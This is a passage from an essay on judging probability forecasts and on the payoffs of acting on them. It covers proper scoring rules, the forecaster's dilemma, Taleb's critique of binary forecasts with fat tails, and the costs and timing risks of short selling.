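Other comparisons give similar results. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional tournament questions. He adds that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

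Now that forecasts are cheap, a supplier can ask about exactly the shops he deals with, which weakens the argument from unknown users. But he still has to choose a forecaster, and he will probably have to rely on a record of answers to other people's questions. Alexander thinks researchers need to find out how far success on tournament questions carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A good tournament record also isn't evidence that the forecasts have helped anyone make a better decision.

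### The Brier score as an average over users

The Brier score can be derived from users' costs and losses, although its formula includes neither. Suppose many users would each lose 1 if a company went bankrupt, and each can avoid the loss by paying *c* in advance. Each user's cost-loss ratio is therefore *c*, which varies between users and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. They all receive the same forecast probability of bankruptcy, *p*. Let *y* be 1 if the company goes bankrupt and 0 if it does not.

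A user whose *c* is below *p* takes the precaution and pays *c*. The others do nothing and pay *y*. The average payment by the whole population is the sum of two integrals:

∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* + ∫ₚ¹ *y* d*c* = *p*²/2 + *y*(1 − *p*)

Because *y* is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the right-hand side can be rearranged as

(*p* − *y*)²/2 + *y*/2

The first term is half the Brier score for this forecast. The second is the average amount users would have paid with a perfect forecast. That amount is zero if the company survives and 1/2 if it fails, because every user would then have taken the precaution. Half the Brier score is therefore the average amount that users lose because the forecast was imperfect.

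For example, suppose the forecast is 30% and the company fails. The 30% of users with the cheapest precautions pay 0.15 each on average, which adds 0.045 to the population's average cost. The other 70% lose 1 each, which adds 0.7. The total is 0.745, which matches the formula's 0.49/2 + 0.5.

The forecaster with the lower Brier score therefore saves this population more money on average, even if some members would do better with the other forecaster, as the builder did in the rain example. The result also lets us convert a change in accuracy into money. If an analyst lowers her Brier score from 0.15 to 0.13, she saves evenly spread users an average of 1% of what each stands to lose, or $100 per decision when the possible loss is $10,000. A real bank might save much more or much less, depending on its thresholds. Murphy published the connection between the Brier score and evenly spread users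 in 1966.

### Every proper score is a mix of decisions

Other populations of users lead to other scores. A single user with threshold *c* loses *c* more on a false alarm, and 1 − *c* more on a missed event, than someone who knew the outcome in advance.

This extra loss is a proper score for the forecast, because the user does best on average when he acts on the true probability. It isn't strictly proper, because all forecasts on the same side of *c* lead him to the same action. That is why the supplier's analyst could report 4% as 100% without reducing his savings.

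An evaluator can combine the scores for many thresholds, giving each whatever weight she likes. The combined score is also proper, because an honest forecast gets the best expected score at every threshold. It is strictly proper if every range of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight.

The converse, which is harder to prove, is that every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted mix of these simple decisions, apart from some technical exceptions. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits John McCarthy (1956) with the first general description of proper scores for events with a finite number of outcomes. Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Mark Schervish proved the converse in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) extended it to forecasts of amounts, such as average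 wind speed.

Savage's approach also shows how to find the weights. They come from the curve of the penalty that an honest forecaster expects at each probability *q*, which is *q*(1 − *q*) for the Brier score. For a proper score, this curve never bends upwards. The weight on each threshold is minus the curve's second derivative there, which measures how much it bends downwards. For the Brier score the weight is 2 everywhere, so all thresholds count equally.

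The *logarithmic score*, or log score, is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its weight at threshold *c* is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is very large near 0 and 1. Levinstein also discusses the *spherical score*, which gives more weight to thresholds near 50%. The table shows how much weight each score gives to some low thresholds, compared with a threshold of 50%.

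| Threshold | Brier score | Log score | Spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These differences can change which forecaster scores better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts Using Information Theory* (Roulston and Smith, 2002) gives an example in which an event has a 25% chance of happening, and one model forecasts 5% while another forecasts 47.5%. The 5% model has the better expected Brier score, 0.228 against 0.238, because its forecast is slightly closer to 25%. But the 47.5% model has the better expected log score, 0.97 against 1.14 using base-2 logarithms.

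The 5% model misleads users with thresholds between 5% and 25%, who should take the precaution but don't. The 47.5% model misleads users with thresholds between 25% and 47.5%, who take the precaution when it isn't worthwhile. The log score gives more weight to lower thresholds, so it favours the 47.5% model, which serves users with those thresholds well.

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average extra loss at every threshold, which they call a *Murphy diagram*. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, she does at least as well on every proper score, so there is no need to argue about which one to use. They cite a 2014 proof by Holzmann and Eulert that this happens when both forecasters make ideal use of their information and one knows everything the other knows. Real forecasters rarely make ideal use of their information, and each often knows something the other doesn't.

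### The log score and a bettor's growth rate

The log score also has a direct meaning for someone who bets. Suppose a market offers odds on whether a company will go bankrupt and charges no fees. If the market's probability for an outcome is *g*, a bet on that outcome pays 1/*g* for every dollar staked. A bettor who follows the *Kelly rule*, published by John Kelly in 1956, divides all her money between the outcomes, staking a fraction *f* on an outcome to which she gives probability *f*. If that outcome happens, her wealth is multiplied by *f*/*g*.

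Taking logarithms gives

log(*f*/*g*) = (−log *g*) − (−log *f*)

The right-hand side is the market's log score minus the bettor's. Over many bets, the average growth rate of her wealth therefore equals the amount by which her average log score is better than the market's. Because the log score is proper, she maximizes her expected growth rate by betting according to the probabilities she actually believes.

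Suppose the market puts the chance of bankruptcy at 20%, and the bettor correctly puts it at 30%. She stakes $30 of her $100 on bankruptcy, which pays five times the stake, and the other $70 on survival, which pays 1.25 times. She ends up with $150 if the company fails and $87.50 if it survives. Over a long series of such bets, her wealth would grow by about 2.9% per bet. If the market's 20% were correct, she would lose about 2.5% per bet.

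She could raise the average payout of a single bet by staking everything on bankruptcy, since a 30% chance of $500 is worth $150 on average. But she would then have a 70% chance of losing all her money and being unable to bet again.

Roulston and Smith tested the idea on forecasts of whether the temperature at London's Heathrow airport would be above or below the average for the time of year. They used nearly two years of forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble. For forecasts up to three days ahead, the average log score was about 0.63, compared with 1 for always forecasting 50%. A bettor who staked this way at even odds could have expected to increase her wealth by 29% per bet. The advantage had disappeared by nine days ahead.

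For an investor, the log score is therefore more useful than knowing only whether a forecast is accurate. A forecaster who agrees with the market has a growth rate of zero, however accurate they both are, because market prices already reflect her information. But the score matches growth exactly only if she can stake any fraction of her wealth at the market's odds and pays no fees. If a bookmaker kept 5% of every payout, the bettor in the example could achieve growth of at most about 2.2% per bet. The supplier can't use the rule at all for a single invoice that he must either insure in full or leave uninsured.

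The log score also heavily penalizes false certainty. A forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, just as a bettor who staked all their money on other outcomes would lose everything. Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to replace zeros with small probabilities unless the event is impossible.

### Judging forecasters by the disasters that happened

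People often judge forecasters only after something has gone badly wrong. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how the public attributed superior ability to economists who had predicted the 2007–08 financial crisis. It also discusses the six scientists and one official whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter in 2012, after they failed to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

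Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened favours those who always predict disaster. Suppose five companies in a hundred fail each year, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. A pessimist gives every company a 100% chance of failing, while an honest forecaster gives each one 5%. On the five failures, the pessimist gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the honest forecaster gets 0.90. On all hundred companies, the pessimist scores 0.95 and the honest forecaster 0.0475. Lerch and colleagues call this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster who expects the public to judge her this way must choose between her reputation and an honest forecast.

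They showed this with 10,000 simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve, where only a third of the variation was predictable. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part. An "unconditional" forecaster always forecast the long-run average. An "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives each forecaster's average squared error.

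| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist does best on the largest outcomes despite being by far the worst overall. This happens only when the events are hard to predict. In simulations where the forecasters could predict most of the variation, the perfect forecaster also did best on the extreme outcomes.

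Scoring every outcome but giving disasters more weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the Brier penalty by ten whenever a company fails. A forecaster who believes the chance of failure is 5% then minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 34%. Any weight that depends on what happened distorts reports in this way, so the score is improper.

An evaluator can safely select cases by what the forecaster said. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, uses the example of a supermarket that forecasts average sales of each item. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so a manager who looked only at those items would conclude that the forecasts were too high, even if they were perfectly calibrated. She should take all the items with a forecast of about five and check whether they sold about five on average. Similarly,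 someone testing forecasts of financial crises should check their calibration over all the years in which the forecaster warned of one, including those without a crisis.

Evaluators who care most about extreme events can also use a *proper weighted score*. For example, they can score each day's forecast probabilities of rainfall above various high levels, including on dry days. False alarms then worsen the score of a forecaster who constantly predicts floods. When Lerch and colleagues applied such a score to the top 5% of the range in their simulation, the perfect forecaster came first with 0.018, narrowly ahead of the unconditional forecaster with 0.019, and the extremist came last with 0.575. They also found that weighting may be unnecessary, since the ordinary log score was at least as good at identifying the better forecaster in many of their tests.

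### Nobody is the average user

The derivation of the Brier score assumes that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but real users' thresholds are not. The ratios that Richardson collected for raisin growers, orchardists and airlines were all between 0.01 and 0.12, a range that gets only 11% of the Brier score's weight. If these were the only users of a forecast, the other 89% would represent decisions that none of them faces. In Roulston and Smith's example, the 47.5% model would serve all of these users well, because it would lead them to take a precaution that they should take. The 5% model has the better Brier score, but it would lead users with thresholds above 5% to skip that precaution.

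Some philosophers would say that accuracy matters for its own sake, regardless of how it is used. Levinstein describes a school called *accuracy-first epistemology*, whose members hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs. But they still need to choose a measure of accuracy, and there are infinitely many strictly proper scores, which can rank the same people differently. Levinstein doubts that any intuitive idea of accuracy could single out one score as correct for everybody.

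Levinstein proposes choosing the score by the decisions a person expects to face. Each threshold's weight should equal the chance of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the amount at stake. If a bank expects ten decisions with thresholds near 5% for every one near 50%, and the stakes are the same, it should give the thresholds near 5% ten times the weight. To score forecasts of whether his house will burn down, Levinstein would use something like the log score, because the difference between a 1% chance and a 0.01% chance greatly affects how much insurance is worth buying. He would depart from the log score at very small probabilities, since he would act the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million. For rain, he would give most of the weight to the middle of the range, where his decisions about umbrellas and picnics change.

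This is a good reply to the objection because it keeps what is valuable about scoring accuracy. The weighted score is still proper, and anyone can calculate it from the forecasts, the outcomes and a published list of weights. The evaluator must publish the weights before the outcomes are known, or she could choose ones that make her favourite forecaster win. She should also leave a little weight on every threshold. If she gave none to thresholds above 12%, a forecaster could replace 20% with 90% without changing the score, and a user the evaluator had overlooked might act on the 90%.

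Choosing the weights requires some knowledge of the users, which supporters of the accuracy view had hoped to do without, but a rough idea is often enough. An evaluator who knows only that most precautions cost little compared with the losses they prevent has a reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score. If she knows nothing about the users, equal weights are a reasonable convention, but using them is still a choice about whose decisions count.

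Weighting thresholds can't represent every user, because all the decisions in the mix depend only on whether an event happens by a given date. However the evaluator sets the weights, a score for the question "Will the retailer go bankrupt by 31 December?" counts a bankruptcy in February and one in November as the same outcome. But a short seller who pays a borrow fee every month and holds the position until the bankruptcy would pay about nine more months of fees if it came in November.

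## The view that the size of the outcome matters more than its probability

An accuracy score for the question "Will the shares fall this month?" treats a fall of 1% and a fall of 90% as the same outcome. For someone who owns the shares, the size of a fall can matter far more than its probability.

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), the former options trader Nassim Taleb makes this point with a story from one of his books. A manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers that it will go up. The manager then looks at the firm's positions and gets angry because the trader has a short position.

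The trader hasn't contradicted himself. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that the market will rise by 1% over the next month and a 30% chance that it will fall by 10%. The average change is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × (−10%) = −2.3%

A short position therefore gains 2.3% on average before costs, although it loses money in seven months out of ten. If the possible fall were only 2%, the average change would be +0.1%, and the trader should own shares instead. His probabilities are the same in both cases, so he can't choose a position from them alone.

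The cost-loss rule also accounts for size, but users can apply it only if they know how large the loss would be. Taleb is mostly concerned with losses and gains whose size nobody knows in advance.

### Binary and open-ended payoffs

Taleb calls a payoff *binary* if it can take only two values, such as a bet that pays a fixed sum if a candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise. Most things people want to protect themselves against have *open-ended* payoffs, which can take many values and have no clear upper limit. His examples of open-ended payoffs include the casualties of a war, the depth of a recession and the sales of a new product. The length of a patient's life can also take many values, although whether the patient survives the year is binary.

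Taleb had drawn the distinction earlier with Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), they warned that decision-makers and researchers often confuse the two types of payoff. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reprints some of their examples. Someone can correctly predict that a company will be profitable without knowing whether it will make $1 or $10 billion. A few people in the early twentieth century foresaw a war between Europe's great powers, but almost nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million people.

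A bet on whether an event happens can't reliably protect against a loss of unknown size. Suppose a factory owner buys a contract that pays her $1 million if the local river floods. A shallow flood would do $200,000 of damage and a deep one $30 million, but the contract pays the same for both. Ordinary insurance pays for the actual damage. Taleb compares such a bet to a health insurance policy that pays a fixed sum to anyone who is "very ill", whatever the illness. The factory owner could add more bets on higher and higher water levels, but she would need infinitely many to match an open-ended loss exactly.

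An investor can even predict an event correctly and lose money because it is larger than expected. By Taleb's account, the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself in 2007 against a collapse in the property market. The market collapsed, but the bank lost $10 billion on its protection because the position gained from a mild fall in prices and lost from a severe one. Taleb represents the position as buying one put option and selling two others with lower fixed prices. The table, which ignores what the options cost, gives an example in which the market starts at 100 and the bank buys a put at 100 and sells puts at 90 and 80.

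| Market falls to | Put bought | Puts sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| 80 | +20 | −10 | +10 |
| 70 | +30 | −30 | 0 |
| 50 | +50 | −70 | −20 |

An investor can forecast an average correctly and still lose money. XIV, an investment product linked to how much share prices moved, failed in February 2018 after a sudden jump in volatility. In Taleb's simplified version, an investor earns 1 − *x*² each day, where *x* is the size of that day's price movement. The investor correctly forecasts that the average movement over a week will be below 1. If the movement is 1 on five days and 0 on two, the average is 0.71 and the investor gains 2. If it is 0 on six days and 5 on one, the average is the same but the investor loses 18.

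### How much the largest losses add

People often underestimate the risk of a large loss because they multiply a threshold by the chance that the loss will exceed it, which counts every loss above the threshold as if it were exactly that amount. For example, if a client has a 1% chance of losing more than $1 million next year, an insurer might calculate that these large losses will cost $10,000 on average, when the true average is higher.

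Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, give a formula for the correct average. Let *P*(*x*) be the chance that the loss exceeds *x*, and let *K* be the threshold. The average cost of losses above *K*, counting all other outcomes as zero, is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity

The first term is the insurer's estimate. The second adds the chances of exceeding every higher level.

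The second term matters less the faster those chances shrink. With *thin tails*, such as the bell curve's, they shrink so fast that losses above a high threshold are usually only slightly above it. For a bell curve with an average of zero, the correct figure is about 1.4 times the simple estimate when one outcome in ten exceeds the threshold, and about 1.06 times when one in 10,000 does. The ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises further.

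When a distribution has *fat tails*, rare extreme outcomes account for much of the average. The usual model is a *power law*, in which the probability of an outcome larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵃ for large *x*. The number *a* is the *tail index*, and a lower index means fatter tails. If *a* is 2, for example, a loss of more than $2 million is a quarter as likely as a loss of more than $1 million, and a loss of more than $4 million is a quarter as likely as a loss of more than $2 million.

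For a power law with *a* above 1, the integral equals *K* × *P*(*K*)/(*a* − 1). Adding the first term and dividing the total by *K* × *P*(*K*) gives

correct average / simple estimate = 1 + 1/(*a* − 1) = *a*/(*a* − 1)

Unlike the ratio for the bell curve, this one doesn't approach 1 as the threshold rises.

| Tail index | Ratio | Average cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 2 | $20,000 |
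| 1.5 | 3 | $30,000 |
| 1.15 | 7.7 | $77,000 |

The chance of a loss above $1 million is 1% in every row, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give the insurer the same answer each time. The insurer would still not know whether a premium of $25,000 was enough. Very fat tails also occur in practice. Taleb notes that the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land, corresponds to a tail index of 1.16.

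He also uses the ratio to criticise psychologists who say that people overestimate rare dangers, such as tornadoes and botulism. People who give too high a probability may be thinking about how much harm a disaster would do, and they may even underestimate the average harm. This is a reasonable objection to treating a mistake about probability as a mistake about risk, but it doesn't show that people estimate the average harm correctly.

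### Shares in a company that will probably fail

Suppose the troubled retailer's shares have dropped to $5. The retailer has an 80% chance of failing, which would make the shares worthless, and a 20% chance of recovering, which would raise them to $40.

| | Retailer fails (80%) | Retailer recovers (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long position | −$5 | +$35 | +$3 |
| Short position | +$5 | −$35 | −$3 |

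The shares are worth buying at $5 even though the retailer will probably fail, because a buyer can lose only the $5 and would gain seven times that if the retailer recovered. If other investors agreed with these figures and cared only about average returns, they would already have pushed the price up to $8, and neither a long nor a short position would earn anything on average.

The economist Robert Merton described this payoff as an option. *Harvards Financial Scientist* (2025), an article on his website, traces his method to a 1970 working paper, and Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, developed it further. In the basic version, which lecture slides from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, summarise, a company has assets worth *V* and a single debt *F* that falls due on a fixed date. If the assets are worth less than the debt on that date, the company defaults and the shareholders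 get nothing. Otherwise they repay the debt and keep the rest. They therefore receive

max(*V* − *F*, 0)

A *call option*, which gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, has the same payoff. The shareholders can, in effect, buy the company's assets from its lenders by repaying the debt, and they will do so only if the assets are worth more than the debt.

An option can become more valuable as it becomes less likely to pay anything. Compare two companies that each owe $100 million. The first will have assets worth $90 million or $110 million next year, with equal probability. The second has an 80% chance of having $50 million and a 20% chance of having $300 million. Both will have $100 million on average. The first company's shareholders receive $5 million on average (0.5 × $10 million), and the second's receive $40 million (0.2 × $200 million), even though the second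 company is much more likely to default. The second company's lenders receive $60 million on average, compared with $95 million for the first's, because lenders cannot get back more than they are owed.

Taleb finds the same pattern in a standard model of prices. If the average stays fixed while uncertainty grows, the chance of success can fall towards zero while the average payoff from success rises. Venture capitalists depend on this when they back risky projects.

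These comparisons hold the average value of the assets fixed. A real retailer's troubles usually lower that average too, and investors may already be overpaying for the chance of a recovery. Merton's model therefore doesn't show that shares in failing companies are a bargain.

### A few companies produce most of the market's gains

The typical outcome can be misleading. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?*, Bessembinder (2018) examined nearly 26,000 US stocks from 1926 to 2016. Only 42.6% of them earned more over their time on the market than one-month Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. When returns were rounded to the nearest 5%, the most common was a loss of 100%. Yet the market as a whole did far better than Treasury bills, and the best 4% of companies accounted for the entire difference.

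The gains have since become more concentrated. In *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets*, Bessembinder (2026) extended the figures to 2025. Over the full century, shareholders gained $91 trillion more than they would have earned from Treasury bills, and 46 companies produced half of that excess. The median stock lost 6.9%, while the average return was more than 30,000%. Worldwide, 2.4% of companies accounted for all the net stock market gains from 1991 to 2020, according to *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, a W. P. Carey School of Business page about Bessembinder's research.

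A forecaster who predicted that every stock in the first study would do worse than Treasury bills would have been right 57% of the time. But an investor who followed that forecast would have missed all the market's gains over Treasury bills.

Compounding explains part of this pattern. In Bessembinder's example, a stock gains or loses 20% each year with equal probability. After two years there is a 25% chance that it is up 44%, a 50% chance that it is down 4%, and a 25% chance that it is down 36%. The average return is zero, but the investor has a 75% chance of losing money. Debt seems to explain little, because Bessembinder found a similar pattern among companies that had almost none. The option that Merton described is therefore probably not the main reason so few stocks produce the gains.

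An investor also needs to own some of the rare winners to benefit from them. Bessembinder simulated investors who held one randomly chosen stock each month for 90 years, and 73% of them did worse than Treasury bills. For someone who can make only a few investments, the probability of a loss still matters even if the average return is excellent. Picking the winners in advance would solve the problem, but *46 firms accounted for half the wealth generated by the stock market* (Morrow, 2026) quotes Bessembinder's warning that this is very different from identifying them afterwards.

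### The short seller's limited gain

Someone who shorts the retailer's stock at $5 has an 80% chance of being right but loses $3 a share on average. The most he can gain is $5 a share, while his possible loss has no limit.

To profit on average, the short seller needs the chance of a recovery to be below $5/$40, or 12.5%. If a recovery would take the shares to $100, the chance must be below 5%. He therefore has to know how high the shares might go as well as how likely the retailer is to fail. Someone who buys the shares can be much less precise, because a larger recovery than she expected only increases her profit.

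A losing position also shrinks for the shareholder but grows for the short seller. If the price falls from $5 to $1, the shareholder has $1 a share left at risk. If it rises from $5 to $40, the short seller owes eight times as much as before, and his broker may force him to close the position before the price comes down again.

Short positions don't always have the worse odds. Taleb's trader was short because the unlikely but large movement was a fall. When a company's shares have already lost most of their value, the unlikely but large movement is a recovery.

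### Could forecasters give more than one probability?

A forecaster can give probabilities for many thresholds, or for the whole range of outcomes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) make this point in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to a paper by Taleb and two co-authors that called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They explain that their tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organisers chose questions about events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance. To study a war that might kill millions, Tetlock and his co-authors would ask for whole distributions and use a score such as the log score, because it heavily penalises false certainty.

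The formula for the average loss supports their reply, because its second term consists entirely of probabilities. If the insurer knew the correct probability of a loss exceeding each threshold, it could calculate the average exactly. In practice, forecasts can cover only a limited range of thresholds. If they covered every threshold from $1 million to $8 million, and the insurer treated any larger loss as $8 million, it would calculate an average cost of $18,750 with a tail index of 2, close to the correct $20,000. With an index of 1.15, it would get about $28,000 instead of $77,000. To reach even 90% of the correct figure, the forecasts would have to cover losses of up to about $1.8 trillion. No ordinary client could lose that much, so the real average would depend largely on the largest possible loss, which can't be determined from the power law.

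Asking for more probabilities therefore works well when tails are moderately fat and poorly when they are extremely fat. Calculating the average from a tail index has a similar weakness. If the true index is 1.25, the insurer's average cost is $50,000, and if it is 1.05, the average cost is $210,000. An insurer that thinks these two values are equally likely should expect an average cost of $130,000, but it would estimate only $77,000 if it used the middle value of 1.15. Taleb proves that uncertainty about the index raises the average.

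When the index is 1 or lower, the average in the model is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put the indexes for wars and pandemics well below 1. An infinite average can't help a government choose between two precautions, because it would seem to justify any expense. This problem affects anyone who ranks risks by their average size, as well as forecasters who rank them by probability.

Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods may barely improve forecasts of very rare events, and that finding out who is well calibrated about them could take centuries. But they argue that people who ignore probabilities can't decide which warnings to take seriously. Someone can describe a possible catastrophe from genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A government can't guard against every catastrophe someone can describe, so it has to judge which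 ones are too improbable to act on, even if it never writes down a number.

They also argue that a decision-maker can be both cautious and well informed. In an illustration loosely based on tournament results, superforecasters who catch 84% of events also raise the alarm on 50% of the occasions when nothing happens. Ordinary forecasters who catch as many events raise it on 67% of those occasions. A government that fears a disaster can accept more false alarms, but better forecasters will still give it fewer.

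Taleb and colleagues reject this compromise and ask whether changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. By the cost-loss rule, it would matter only to users whose cost-loss ratios lie between those two figures. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a US president who learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1% to 10%. That change would newly justify any precaution costing between 1% and 10% of the loss it prevents, which could include some very large programmes. Tetlock and colleagues have the stronger argument, since the size of a disaster is a reason to care about small probabilities, provided that someone can estimate them.

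Taleb's most practical advice is to change the payoff instead of improving the forecast. The factory owner can buy insurance that covers whatever damage a flood does. The short seller can buy a call option that lets him purchase the retailer's shares at $10, which limits his loss to $5 a share plus the price of the option. He no longer needs to know whether a recovery would take the shares to $40 or $100. But the option expires on a fixed date, so if he hasn't been proved right about the retailer by then, he must buy another one to stay protected.

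## Why a short position needs a date and a long position often does not

In a 2018 AVC post, Fred Wilson described timing as the main difficulty in investing. An investor who correctly predicts an event can profit only by also predicting when it will happen or by holding on until it does, and Wilson thought that most investors can't bear to hold on. Venture capitalists and other owners can at least pay to wait, although the cost reduces their returns. Wilson watched streaming video over a slow dial-up modem in 1997, and YouTube succeeded with the idea ten years later.

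Gwern's essay *Timing Technology* collects many cases like this. It begins with Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers predicted much of what later happened with broadband and smartphones, though few of them became rich from it. Investors in the online shop Pets.com were right that Americans would buy pet food on the internet, but their shares became almost worthless. Chewy, which later ran much the same business, was worth about $30 billion in mid-2021. Gwern concludes that people can often foresee a technology but rarely when it will succeed, and that foreseeing the technology is nearly useless to an individual who doesn't know the timing.

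These examples show that bad timing can ruin a good forecast for shareholders as well as short sellers, but not how often it does, because Gwern chose them knowing how they ended. Short sellers are in a harder position because nearly everything they have to pay increases with time, the share price, or both.

### What waiting costs a short seller

The borrow fee is the most predictable cost for the short seller who borrowed 1,000 of the retailer's shares and sold them at $20. He owes it every day until he closes the position, as Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg (2014) explain, but the fee can change. They quote the columnist Matt Levine, who wrote that shares in the nutrition company Herbalife were not especially hard to borrow but were risky to borrow, because a takeover bid could suddenly make them much more expensive to short.

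He also owes the lender any dividends, as the SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* (updated in September 2026) confirms. A dividend of $0.50 a share would cost him $500. The share price usually drops by about the same amount when a dividend is paid, so he may get most of this back when he buys the shares, but he has to pay the $500 first.

Collateral is often a bigger problem. He started with $30,000 in his account, $10,000 of it his own. Suppose his broker requires the account to hold at least 130% of the current value of the borrowed shares. If the price rises to $25, he needs $32,500 and must add $2,500. If it rises to $40, he needs $52,000. By then he will have put in $32,000 of his own money for a position that can earn him at most $20,000.

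His fees also rise as the position grows. At $40, a borrow fee of 10% costs him $4,000 a year instead of $2,000. He can return the position to its original size by buying back half the shares, but that makes the loss on those shares permanent.

The lender can also ask for the shares back, which is called a *recall*. The broker will try to borrow replacements from another lender. If it can't find any, the short seller must close his position by buying shares at whatever price he can get. *Short Squeezes and Their Consequences* (Schultz, 2023) uses the term *short squeeze* for this. Traders also use it more loosely for a price rise that forces some short sellers to buy, which pushes the price up further and forces out others.

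D'Avolio (2002), in *The market for borrowing stock*, found that recalls and unusually high fees were rare on average in eighteen months of data from a large lending intermediary. Drawing on that work, Engelberg and colleagues estimate that lenders recall about 2% of stock loans in any month. If the risk were the same every month, a position held for a year would have a 22% chance of at least one recall. Most recalls are harmless because the broker finds other shares, and Schultz concludes that squeezes are very unlikely for most stocks. But he finds that they are not unusual for the hardest stocks to borrow, and that short sellers of these stocks miss out on significant profits when a squeeze makes them close early.

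US rules also limit how long a trader can stay short without borrowed shares. According to the SEC's *Key Points About Regulation SHO*, a broker must have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow a share before accepting an order to short it. If the shares from a short sale don't arrive on time, the firm that clears the trade must generally buy or borrow them by the start of trading on the next settlement day.

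### A share that is certain to fail

A simple model shows how much these costs matter. In it, interest rates are zero, and a share that pays no dividends trades at 100. The share will certainly become worthless, but nobody knows when.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the market believes that a share priced at 100 has a hazard rate of 10% a year of collapsing to zero. Investors who care only about average returns will hold it only if its price rises by 10% a year until the collapse, to make up for the risk. These rates apply continuously, so over a full year the chance of a collapse is 9.5%, and a share that survives is worth 110.5. The average value after a year is therefore 0.905 × 110.5, or 100. The share resembles a bubble, since everyone who buys it hopes to sell before the collapse.

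Suppose an analyst discovers that the true hazard rate is 20%. An owner gains 10% a year from the rising price and loses 20% a year on average from the risk of collapse, so on average she loses 10% a year overall. If she keeps the share, its average value will be about 90 after one year and 61 after five. She should sell today, even if she doesn't know when the price will collapse.

She may regret selling for a long time. The share has an 82% chance of surviving the next year and a 37% chance of surviving five years, in which case it will trade at 165. But she gave up only a gain that she had no good reason to expect. Knowing the date of the collapse would still help her. If she knew it was exactly four years away, she could hold the share for three years and sell it at 135.

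The short seller sells a borrowed share at 100. Suppose he can find enough collateral to keep the position open until the price doubles, which takes 6.9 years at 10% a year. If the collapse comes first, he gains 100. If it doesn't, his broker makes him buy the share back at 200, and he loses 100. The chance that the share survives that long is

e^(−0.2 × 6.9) = 25%

His average profit before fees is therefore 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50.

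His fees depend on the price of the share and on how long it survives. If the yearly fee is a fraction *f* of the share's current value, the average total is

*f* × ∫ 100 × e^(0.1*t*) × e^(−0.2*t*) d*t* = 500*f*

where the integral runs from 0 to 6.9 years. The first exponential is the rise in the price, and the second is the chance that the share has survived to time *t*. On average, he pays five times the yearly fee on a share worth 100.

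| Yearly borrow fee | Average total fees | Average profit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +50 |
| 3% | 15 | +35 |
| 10% | 50 | 0 |
| 15% | 75 | −25 |

The analyst is right in every row, and the shareholder should sell in every row unless she can earn the fee by lending out her share. The short seller makes money only if the fee is below 10%. Evidence Investor reports a median fee of 0.375% a year in Schultz's data and a 95th percentile of 11%. Most shares are therefore cheap enough to borrow, but the ones that many people expect to collapse may not be.

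The break-even fee has a simple explanation. For every dollar of shares he is short, the short seller gains the true hazard rate each year on average, and he loses the rate at which the price rises plus the fee:

average yearly gain = true hazard rate − price growth − borrow fee

If the true hazard rate is 20% and the price grows by 10%, the short seller has 10% left to pay the fee. More collateral would let him earn what remains after the fee for longer, but if the fee is above 10%, he would still expect to lose money.

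### When "it will fail" is true and bad advice

Now suppose the true hazard rate is only 5%. The company is still certain to fail, and half of such companies would fail within 14 years, but the market is too pessimistic. The owner gains 10% a year from the rising price and loses 5% to the risk of collapse, so she gains 5% a year on average by keeping the share.

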